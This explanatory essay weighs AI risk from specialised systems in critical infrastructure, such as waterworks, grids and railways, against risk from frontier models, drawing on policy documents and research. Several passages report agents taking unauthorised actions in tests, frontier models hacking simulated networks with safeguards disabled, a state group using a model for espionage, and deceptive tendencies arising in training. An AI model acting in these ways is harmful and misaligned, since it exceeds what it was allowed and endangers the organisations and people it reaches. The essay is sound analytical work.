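# Does serious AI risk lie in specialised applications by smaller developers, or in frontier models?

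## What is a specialised AI system, and how does it differ from a frontier model?

A specialised AI system is one built or adapted for a single domain or task. An example is software that has learned from past readings how much chlorine to add at a town's waterworks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and able to do many different tasks, that is at or near the highest capability of its time. The models behind the best chatbots are examples. People who study AI risk disagree about which is more worrying. Much safety research and several recent laws focus on frontier models and the few companies that train them, because a model that can write software and explain virology might also help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Others point out that the chlorine software already controls what goes into the drinking water of thousands of households, and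 that the firm that sold it may have no safety staff.

The contrast between specialised applications by smaller developers and frontier models mixes how general a system is with how large its developer is. The two often go together, since only a rich company can pay to train a frontier model, but all four combinations exist.

| | Smaller developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised system** | RFdiffusion, a protein-design model from a University of Washington laboratory | Waymo Driver, the self-driving system of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo |
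| **General-purpose model** | Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model from the French start-up Mistral AI | GPT-5, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2025 |

RFdiffusion only designs proteins. Waymo's system is just as narrow, since it can only drive, yet Alphabet, Google's parent company, has put billions of dollars into it. Mistral AI was less than a year old when it released Mistral 7B in 2023. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its learned parameters, run it and modify it. It could hold a conversation and write simple code, but it was never near the frontier. A rule for large companies would therefore cover Waymo but not RFdiffusion or Mistral 7B, while a rule for general-purpose models would not cover Waymo. Some claims about "small developers" are really about narrow systems, and vice versa.

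There is no sharp boundary between specialised and general AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested calling training data broad when it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A huge scrape of the web would qualify and a set of weather records would not, though they conceded that the idea might be too vague for a legal definition. Protein models are a borderline case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to many tasks, from predicting how proteins interact to designing small ring-shaped ones. But all those tasks are within biology, so when the question is what a small laboratory could do with data from one domain, these models count as specialised.

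### Three routes to a specialised system

A developer without a frontier laboratory's budget can train a narrow model from scratch, fine-tune an existing model, or add instructions, data and tools to a general-purpose model. These options differ in price and in how much of the finished product the developer controls.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output it gives for a given input. During training, the developer feeds in examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce errors in the output. The work involved is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion such operations a second, or about 1.9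 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that recurs in American policy, 10,000 of these chips would have to run for about a year.

Training a narrow model from scratch can sit far down that scale. Eight A100s running for a week supply about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost roughly $2,700, assuming a rent of two dollars per chip-hour. The data and the people often cost more, such as radiologists' time to label scans or years of readings from a plant's own sensors. Some narrow systems, such as Waymo's, are expensive. Training from scratch gives the developer full control over the data, how the model works and when it changes. No upstream company can alter the model, but none has tested it either.

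Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer who further trains a general-purpose model on radiological images. They put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the reported cost of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at about $10,000. The second figure excludes pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from broad data. A small developer who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay for that stage.

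Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training. But they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. A developer that fine-tunes a model has only partial control over it. The developer chooses the new examples and, with an open-weight model, holds the resulting parameters, but the model keeps much of what it learned in pre-training, including faults and dangerous knowledge the developer may not know about.

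Wrapping does not change the model's parameters. The application developer, meaning a firm or person who builds a product on a model that someone else trained, typically pays for access to a general-purpose model over the internet. The developer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a store of documents, and adds tools such as a web browser or a link to a company database. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems for this reason: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A start-up can do the same on a smaller scale and sell the result as an assistant for nurses or plant operators.

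A developer that builds an application on a provider's existing model pays for engineering and testing, and usually a fee that grows with use, but not for training the model. The developer decides which information reaches the model and which equipment it can operate. The provider controls the model itself and may update or withdraw it, and the developer usually cannot inspect its internal workings.

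The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital or a water utility, and it is often not the organisation that built the system. A deployer may have trained nothing and still make the choices that matter most for safety, such as whether the software recommends a chlorine dose or sets it, and whether anyone on the night shift can overrule it. Those choices matter more when AI is connected to operational technology, because a wrong output can then move a machine. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

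Water supply is also critical infrastructure, meaning a service whose failure would endanger life, safety or the economy. Operators of critical infrastructure can be small. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed that June, names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among them.

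### The parts of a risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause one. Specialists in natural disasters add exposure, which is who and what the hazard could reach, and vulnerability, which is how badly it would harm them. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with almost no exposure. Sound buildings make a city less vulnerable to the same earthquake.

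Suppose a sensor at the waterworks drifts and gives wrong readings, and the dosing software, which was trained on accurate ones, starts to add far too much chlorine. This failure is the hazard, and the exposure is the number of households on the supply. The vulnerability depends largely on things unrelated to AI, such as whether the outlet has an independent alarm, whether the pump is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, and whether an operator remembers how to run the plant by hand.

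A frontier model can do so many things that nobody can list all its possible hazards in advance. Its exposure is also enormous, since leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. But many of those users can ignore a bad answer, which makes them less vulnerable than a household that depends on its tap water. Most frontier policy tries to measure a model's capability, which is evidence mainly about hazard and reveals little about exposure or vulnerability. A modest model in a poorly protected plant may therefore carry more risk than a highly capable one in a chat window, while a crude control system behind a good mechanical cut-off may carry hardly any.

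Harm can also come about in different ways. It can be accidental, as with the drifting sensor, or result from deliberate misuse, as when an intruder takes over the dosing software or a would-be attacker gets a chatbot to help with the planning. Gradual social harm has no single moment at which it happens. For example, operators might lose the skill to manage without the software after relying on it for ten years, and this loss would not appear in any incident log.

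Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI in much the same way, into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's independent judgement. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This risk is a major part of the case for monitoring frontier models, but it hardly arises for a specialised system such as a chlorine doser.

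The distinction affects which evidence is useful. Accident records can show how often a kind of system fails, but they are poor evidence about misuse, because the feared attack may be one that nobody has tried yet. Gradual harm shows up only in comparisons over years.

### How "frontier" became a policy category

In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are, roughly, general-purpose models that others can adapt. The group singled out frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread fast.

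They deliberately excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a model that searches for more toxic compounds. They reasoned that anyone who builds such a model intends the harm or could at least foresee it, so targeted law suits it better, and where existing law falls short a change would be "appropriate and urgent". This reasoning works well for a model that finds toxic compounds but less well for the waterworks, where nobody built the dosing software to be dangerous and the trouble comes from its failure.

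Governments adopted the idea within months. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so even this early compute rule covered one kind of specialised system. A separate section required agencies to assess how deploying AI in critical infrastructure might make it more vulnerable to failure and attack.

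Days later, governments at a summit in England agreed on a wider definition. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes in the frontier both general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a later British government definition that mentions only general-purpose systems, and its "frontier AI developers" exclude firms that build products on other companies' systems. But it adds that biological design tools and other advanced narrow systems in high-risk domains may need similar scrutiny.

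Compute became the marker for frontier models largely because developers can give regulators an estimate before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Compute also tracks capability, since researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts its data. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares smaller firms the paperwork.

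A compute threshold that policymakers chose partly to leave small developers alone is not evidence that those developers are harmless. Heim and Koessler do not use it that way. They call compute a crude proxy, accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and want most AI rules not to depend on compute.

Training compute has become a weaker marker of frontier models, even among general-purpose systems. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argued that small, open-weight and cheaply augmented models would escape rules designed around giant data centres. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, gave the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The o1 models owed much of their strength to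 extra computation while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, and counted five to ten such companies in the United States. They set narrow systems aside as a separate problem.

The US federal government has since dropped its compute threshold. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409 defines no compute threshold and leaves the National Security Agency to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" from classified tests of hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

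The new order describes local utilities as organisations that need better defences, perhaps with a frontier model's help. The 2023 order also addressed what might go wrong with the AI that such operators install themselves.

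## Why do some people put frontier models first and others specialised uses?

People who disagree about this often accept the same facts. Serious harm requires a system that can cause it and some connection between that system and the people it could hurt. Those who put frontier models first focus on what the system can do, while those who put specialised uses first focus on its connection to people.

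### The case for frontier models

The argument has four premises:

1. What a system can do sets a ceiling on the harm it can cause.
2. New dangerous abilities appear in frontier models before they appear elsewhere.
3. A single frontier model reaches a huge number of people and products.
4. Few companies train frontier models, so a government can watch them all.

If all four are true, a regulator with a small staff should start at the frontier.

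The idea of a ceiling is clearest for misuse. Someone misusing the chlorine software could at worst poison the households on one supply, whereas a model that finds unknown flaws in common software could help an attacker get into thousands of organisations. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), many products built on general-purpose models, such as legal assistants and language-learning apps, add little to what the most capable systems can already do, although a third-party coding agent may be much more capable than the model it is built on. Accidents fit this idea less well, because their ceiling depends on the equipment the software controls, such as the gates of a large dam. Biological AI tools may be another exception, since they are narrow but might help someone design a dangerous virus.

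Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that perhaps the most important reason to start at the frontier is that new abilities appear there first, where society is least prepared. Tests of hacking ability in 2026 support this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes trials on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges, and by the start of December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest in every completed run without human help, even though it had stronger security and the designers had planted no way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed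 at every attempt.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It puts the cost of the model's quickest run, which took a little over five hours, at about $50. The tests therefore show what the models can do against a passive target, and how cheaply, but not how often they would succeed against a company defending itself.

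Attackers have already used frontier models. Nguyen recounts in *Scaling Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for espionage against roughly thirty targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) reported that agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps on their own, have also taken unauthorised actions during tests.

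The reach of frontier models matters for misuse because software is easy to copy, so an attacker can run a thousand agents as easily as one. It also matters for accidents. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a systematic flaw in a model's training data or written guidelines reaches every deployment at once, unless something downstream catches it. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a faulty part. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an attack on a widely used model could disrupt systems across the economy even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own, and they compare the companies that run such models to large banks. This wide reach is a reason to watch the biggest developers however capable their models are, but it does not apply to a chlorine-dosing model that a small supplier trained from scratch.

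The small number of companies is the least secure of the four premises. Ball thought it made frontier development "relatively legible to the law", but other developers soon catch up. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made available for download in November. On three new cyber ranges it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

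A government that watches only frontier companies therefore gets a few months' warning of what many other people will be able to do. Ball gives this warning as one reason to start with those companies. It helps anyone who can prepare in that time, but it does not stop others from gaining the same abilities.

### The case for specialised uses

The opposing argument can take the same form:

1. A system can do harm only through a connection to the world, such as a pump it controls or a person who acts on its advice.
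2. Deployers decide what that connection is.
3. Small organisations have less expertise in AI safety.
4. Outsiders pay least attention to the systems that small organisations build and use.

On this view, the dangerous combinations will mostly arise in ordinary workplaces, where nobody is testing for them.

Singhal draws on a long-standing principle in safety engineering that safety belongs to a whole system, including its people, and never to a single component. Frontier companies publish safety frameworks that limit what their models may do and promise safeguards. Singhal regards these frameworks as closer to security than to safety, because they keep a model within limits its developer set, and a hospital can remain unsafe even when the model it uses stays within those limits. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also concludes that work on model behaviour alone will miss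 some of the most consequential risks. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither measures how much harm arises this way.

Some people who study frontier AI have begun to include the systems built on a model in their definition of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as models at the limit of capability in general-purpose or specialised domains, together with the agents and robots built on them. By that definition, whether a system counts as frontier AI depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings as well as its model.

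Deployers usually control those permissions, but there are important exceptions. An attacker's hacking agent can reach a utility through its existing internet connections, even if the utility has never bought any AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. In other cases the deployer is the frontier company itself, and hospitals and water utilities have no say in how it uses its systems internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, for instance to automate AI research.

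Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some faults, such as a tendency to deceive users, would arise during a model's training, and that a deployer could rarely detect them. A deployer could still limit the damage by restricting what the model can access.

The evidence about expertise is mostly indirect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against cyberattacks that use AI. An organisation that cannot afford security staff probably cannot afford people to test its AI either, but that is an inference. Small developers do have some advantages. For example, a company that sells only dosing software for waterworks may understand how they work far better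 than a frontier laboratory does.

AI safety researchers concentrate on the frontier, but small organisations can face scrutiny from regulators too. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their international report to risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. A supplier of dosing software falls outside both the report and these frameworks, but it may still answer to an industry regulator. Buhl and colleagues note that makers of autonomous vehicles already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Buhl and colleagues chose to work on frontier systems partly because these pose new problems for the method. Ball also tentatively judged existing law reasonably suited to self-driving cars, robots and drones.

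### What each side proposes

In an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest developers first. Their sample law would apply to any organisation that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Such a company might have to regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models, including models used only internally. Start-ups would be exempt, and the essay leaves narrow machine learning aside.

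Some people who put frontier models first distrust rules that start from uses, because there are so many uses. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking and health care. On their reading, an employer who posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed both documents, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. The bill would also have made deployers answer technical questions that AI researchers might struggle with. This counts against the bill, but also supports the claim that deployers lack expertise.

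Their proposal would miss dangers behind the frontier, as they acknowledge. Models well short of the best might one day help many people make biological weapons, for example. They reply that the leading companies would still create risks of their own, such as new kinds of deception during training, and that somebody would have to study them. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangers behind the frontier, though they would support heavy spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Their reply is a good defence of regulating large developers, but it doesn't justify leaving specialised systems until later. The spending they support is also close to what the other side wants from the start.

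In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor start from how AI is deployed. They treat it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. In earlier work, they collected about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed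 more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads.

This claim is a problem for people who worry most about specialised uses. The risk they describe comes from deployment, and if hospitals and utilities are slow to adopt AI, fewer of their systems will be exposed to its failures. But the evidence for the claim is limited, because the 50 applications made decisions about individuals, and their history is a poor guide to how quickly a utility will let software run its pumps.

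Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie downstream of the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the model cannot be relied on to block only the fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on risk in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their summary, Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but fears that it could quickly become dangerous in many new domains, because its abilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee. Slow adoption does not protect against this, because a criminal can use a hacking agent without the procurement approval that a hospital would need.

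In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers need not wait, and say AI may again upset the balance between attack and defence. In 2025 they were more confident that automated searches for software flaws would favour defenders. They still prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to limits on what companies may release. They argue that restricting models would gain defenders only a few months, because open-weight models are so close behind, whereas helping power grid operators find and fix weaknesses would protect the grid against any attacker. They concede that resilience requires many organisations to act together, and that the US government has a poor record of coordinating such efforts. The cyber range results make this problem more serious, because a small hospital may need more than a few months to repair its defences.

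By November 2026 the two positions had moved closer together. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence. They differ from people who put frontier models first mainly in where they would direct additional effort.

*Critical Risks* (2024), a proposal from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, has a different motive. It favours aiming any AI regulation at the most critical infrastructure, so that the rest of the economy can use the technology freely. The incidents it cites are cyberattacks and a winter storm, none of them caused by AI, and it says that AI was not yet widely used in water, power or pipelines. Its case rests on how much damage follows when such services fail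 for any reason.

American policy defines critical infrastructure so broadly that a rule for it could apply to almost everyone. The definition covers 16 sectors, which include casinos, ride-sharing and the makers of perfume and vehicle paint. By official figures, three of those sectors (chemicals, commercial facilities and health care) make up more than half of the economy. To avoid this problem, the Mercatus Center says Congress should first write a much shorter list of systemically important assets, an idea it takes from a 2020 commission on cybersecurity.

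A short list would solve that problem but somewhat weaken the argument for specialised uses. It would probably leave out a small town's waterworks, although small operators have the fewest safety staff. Listing both the largest plants and the suppliers whose software runs in thousands of small ones would partly address this.

### An illustrative calculation

Part of the disagreement is about numbers. In an invented example, organisations run 10,000 specialised systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills two people. That gives an average of ten failures and 20 deaths a year. One frontier model has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, which gives 100 expected deaths a year, five times as many. If that chance is instead 1 in 100,000, the figure drops to ten, half as many as for the specialised systems.

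| Case | Chance per year | Deaths each time | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 specialised systems, failing independently | 1 in 1,000 for each system | 2 | 20 |
| One frontier model, higher estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| One frontier model, lower estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 specialised systems with one shared fault | 1 in 1,000 for all together | 20,000 | 20 |

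Someone who ranks the risks by expected deaths should put the frontier model first if they think the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 50,000, and the specialised use first if they think it is lower.

If the specialised systems fail independently, the yearly toll will be between 8 and 32 deaths about 96 per cent of the time, so a few years of complete records would help correct a bad estimate. But the records are patchy. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, relies on news reports, so it can miss accidents that no journalist noticed.

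Records are almost no help in estimating the risk from the frontier model. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a decade without one is 99.9 per cent, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.99 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely favour one estimate over the other, even though the two estimates lead to opposite rankings of frontier models and specialised uses. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) makes the same criticism of regulation, where officials often talk of risk without knowing what frontier models will do or how likely it is.

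Tests can reduce part of this uncertainty. The cyber ranges give evidence about whether a model could break into a network, but not about whether someone will try or whether a million people would die as a result. Governments still have to decide what to do while those questions are open. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed.

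Expected deaths are also only one way to compare the cases. By that measure, 20 deaths every year are equal to a million deaths once in 50,000 years. Many people would not consider them equal, because a society can recover from the first much more easily. Buhl and colleagues illustrate another approach with a sample safety limit, under which the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 10 million a year. The imaginary frontier model exceeds that limit by a factor of 1,000 or 100, depending on the estimate. The 10,000 specialised systems easily meet it as long as they fail independently, since no single failure kills more than two people.

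The systems would not meet the limit if they all shared one faulty part. Suppose this part has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making every system fail together, killing 20,000 people at once. The expected number of deaths is still 20 a year, but the chance of such a failure is 10,000 times the limit.

These figures leave out the deaths that the systems prevent. If people doing the same jobs by hand would make mistakes that killed 30 people a year, the 10,000 specialised systems save a net ten lives a year.

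## How could specialised AI cause serious harm in critical infrastructure?

Most AI in power grids, waterworks and transport networks makes a prediction or raises an alarm, and a person decides what to do. Some AI controls equipment directly. Either way, a wrong output usually hurts people only when safeguards such as a mechanical limit, a second sensor or an alert operator also fail.

### What AI does today

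*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sorts AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. Sensors and valves at the lowest level supply data for training models. Just above them are controllers, small industrial computers that start motors and open valves. Some newer controllers run simple models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Higher up, predictive models detect early signs of faults, estimate when a machine will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Large language models are mostly in the office networks at the top, where they sometimes process data exported from the plant.

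Grid operators rely heavily on forecasts because electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve these forecasts and give control-room staff recommendations when conditions change quickly. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also want human experts to stay involved (*An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead*, 2024). Researchers have proposed using AI to predict water consumption and treat wastewater. In transport, its uses include predicting wear on train wheels, timing traffic lights and driving vehicles.

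Nobody knows how common these uses are. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) describe reports they reviewed before a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology and fairly limited use of older kinds of AI. They found no current use of AI in the water sector's operational technology, but the government's information on that sector was dated and short on detail. Many of the uses in the literature existed only in laboratories or small trials.

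Other accounts describe faster adoption. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*, operators from major firms to one-person local water authorities now widely deploy high-risk uses of AI. Lee (2026) warned in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their equipment. OpenMined promotes privacy technology and Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial cybersecurity, so both have a stake in the problem they describe.

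An operator might also acquire AI without looking for it, for example when a small utility replaces an old controller. CISA and its partners note that suppliers increasingly build AI models into their devices, such as models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, and that some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

### How a wrong output could reach people

A model could underestimate electricity demand for a freezing evening, leaving too few power stations ready when people turn up their heating. The grid operator can call on reserve plants, buy power from neighbouring grids and pay large factories to use less. If that is not enough, the operator cuts off some districts in turn, because a grid that stays short of power can collapse. These cuts prevent a much longer blackout, but they can kill people who depend on electric heating or on medical equipment at home.

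People have less time to react when a model controls equipment directly. If the model sends too much power through a line, automatic switches called protective relays, which work independently of the model, disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. This saves the line from damage, but its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. A local error can therefore spread even when every relay works as designed.

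At the waterworks with the drifting sensor, a second sensor that shuts off the supply at the outlet, or an operator who tests samples by hand, could keep an overdose from reaching households. Such safeguards are much stronger when they are independent. In an invented example, the software orders a dangerous dose once a year, the outlet sensor fails to stop it one time in 100, and the operator's test misses it one time in 20. Dangerous water then reaches households about once in 2,000 years. But if the outlet shut-off relies on the same faulty sensor as the software, it offers no protection, and the figure becomes once in 20 years, even though the AI model is no less reliable than before.

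Maintenance errors take longer to do harm. A railway might use a model to predict when wheel bearings will wear out. If the model misses a failing bearing, the bearing can overheat and derail a train. Trackside heat detectors and scheduled inspections should find the fault before that happens. The danger grows if the railway cuts back those inspections to save money because the model has done well so far. CISA and its partners give a fictional example in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent. The only risk they list is replacing parts too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the generator supplies a hospital.

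Traffic lights show how a simple design can limit the harm from a bad output. Software may decide how long each light stays green, but a separate device switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting directions have a green light together. A bad timing model can therefore cause long queues, and perhaps delay an ambulance, but it cannot easily cause a collision by giving everyone a green light at once.

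### Why safeguards fail together

Models tend to be least reliable in unusual conditions, when equipment and staff are also under most strain. During the record cold in Texas in February 2021, electricity demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 and an extreme one of 67 (Kroposki 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). A model trained on earlier winters would have had few or no examples of such demand. AI did not cause the blackouts that followed, which had more to do with power plants and gas supplies freezing. But a forecasting error then would have come when the reserves that normally make up for such errors were already failing.

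Conditions can also change slowly. If a waterworks starts using a new source or replaces its pumps, the relationships its model learned may no longer hold. Engineers call this loss of accuracy "drift". It is hard to notice because the model keeps producing plausible numbers.

Bad sensor data can mislead both software and people. A sensor may be worn or dirty, or an intruder may change live readings or corrupt the data used for training. If the operator's screen shows the same false reading that the software received, the operator has no reason to overrule the software. CISA and its partners therefore suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear.

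People also come to rely on a system that is usually right. An operator who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may stop examining them, and after several years may no longer know how to run the plant without them. CISA and its partners list both problems. Losing this skill is particularly serious because manual operation is the standard fallback when automation fails, and a plant's emergency plan may assume that someone on shift can still do it.

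### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a utility uses AI to check once a minute for signs of a dangerous fault, which makes 525,600 checks in a year. Five of those checks coincide with a real fault. The detector gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the others and detects 90 per cent of the real faults. On average it produces:

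- **False alarms:** 525,595 × 0.001 ≈ 526
- **True alarms:** 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

Only 4.5 of the roughly 530 alarms a year are real (0.85 per cent). Staff get about ten false alarms a week and a real one about every twelve weeks. If they dismiss nine in ten alarms without investigating, they will respond to only 0.45 real faults a year, less than one in ten of the total. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the detector finds 90 per cent of faults.

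The cause is that real faults are rare. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, but requiring two independent detectors to agree helps a lot.

| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Real faults detected, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 526 | 4.5 | 0.85% |
| One detector that finds every fault | 526 | 5 | 0.94% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 0.5 | 4.05 | 89% |

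With two detectors, the utility misses about one fault a year, up from one every two years, but the staff have good reason to take every alarm seriously. This improvement depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes, and two models that use the same sensor would often be wrong at the same time. The example also assumes that each fault lasts for only one check. Many real faults last longer, so a utility could wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone, if the delay were acceptable.

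For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. They add that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. Control rooms are already busy, and Kroposki points out that ordinary weather can set off many alarms. A 2024 report from a working group on machine learning in grid operation at CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, describes data overload and the mental burden on operators as problems that AI might relieve. Whether AI relieves them or makes them worse depends largely on how many alarms it adds.

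### What has gone wrong so far

Documented accidents are scarce. Neither CISA and its partners nor Crichton and colleagues identify a case in which a specialised AI system caused a blackout, poisoning or injury at a utility. They describe how such systems could fail and what people in these industries fear.

The best-known recent incidents are cyberattacks. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), Iranian state-sponsored hackers attacked Israeli-made controllers at American municipal water facilities in late 2023 through the devices' internet connections, and locked the operators out. The water authorities took the affected systems offline and ran them by hand. AI did not fail in this case, but a utility whose staff had forgotten how to run the plant manually would have been much worse off.

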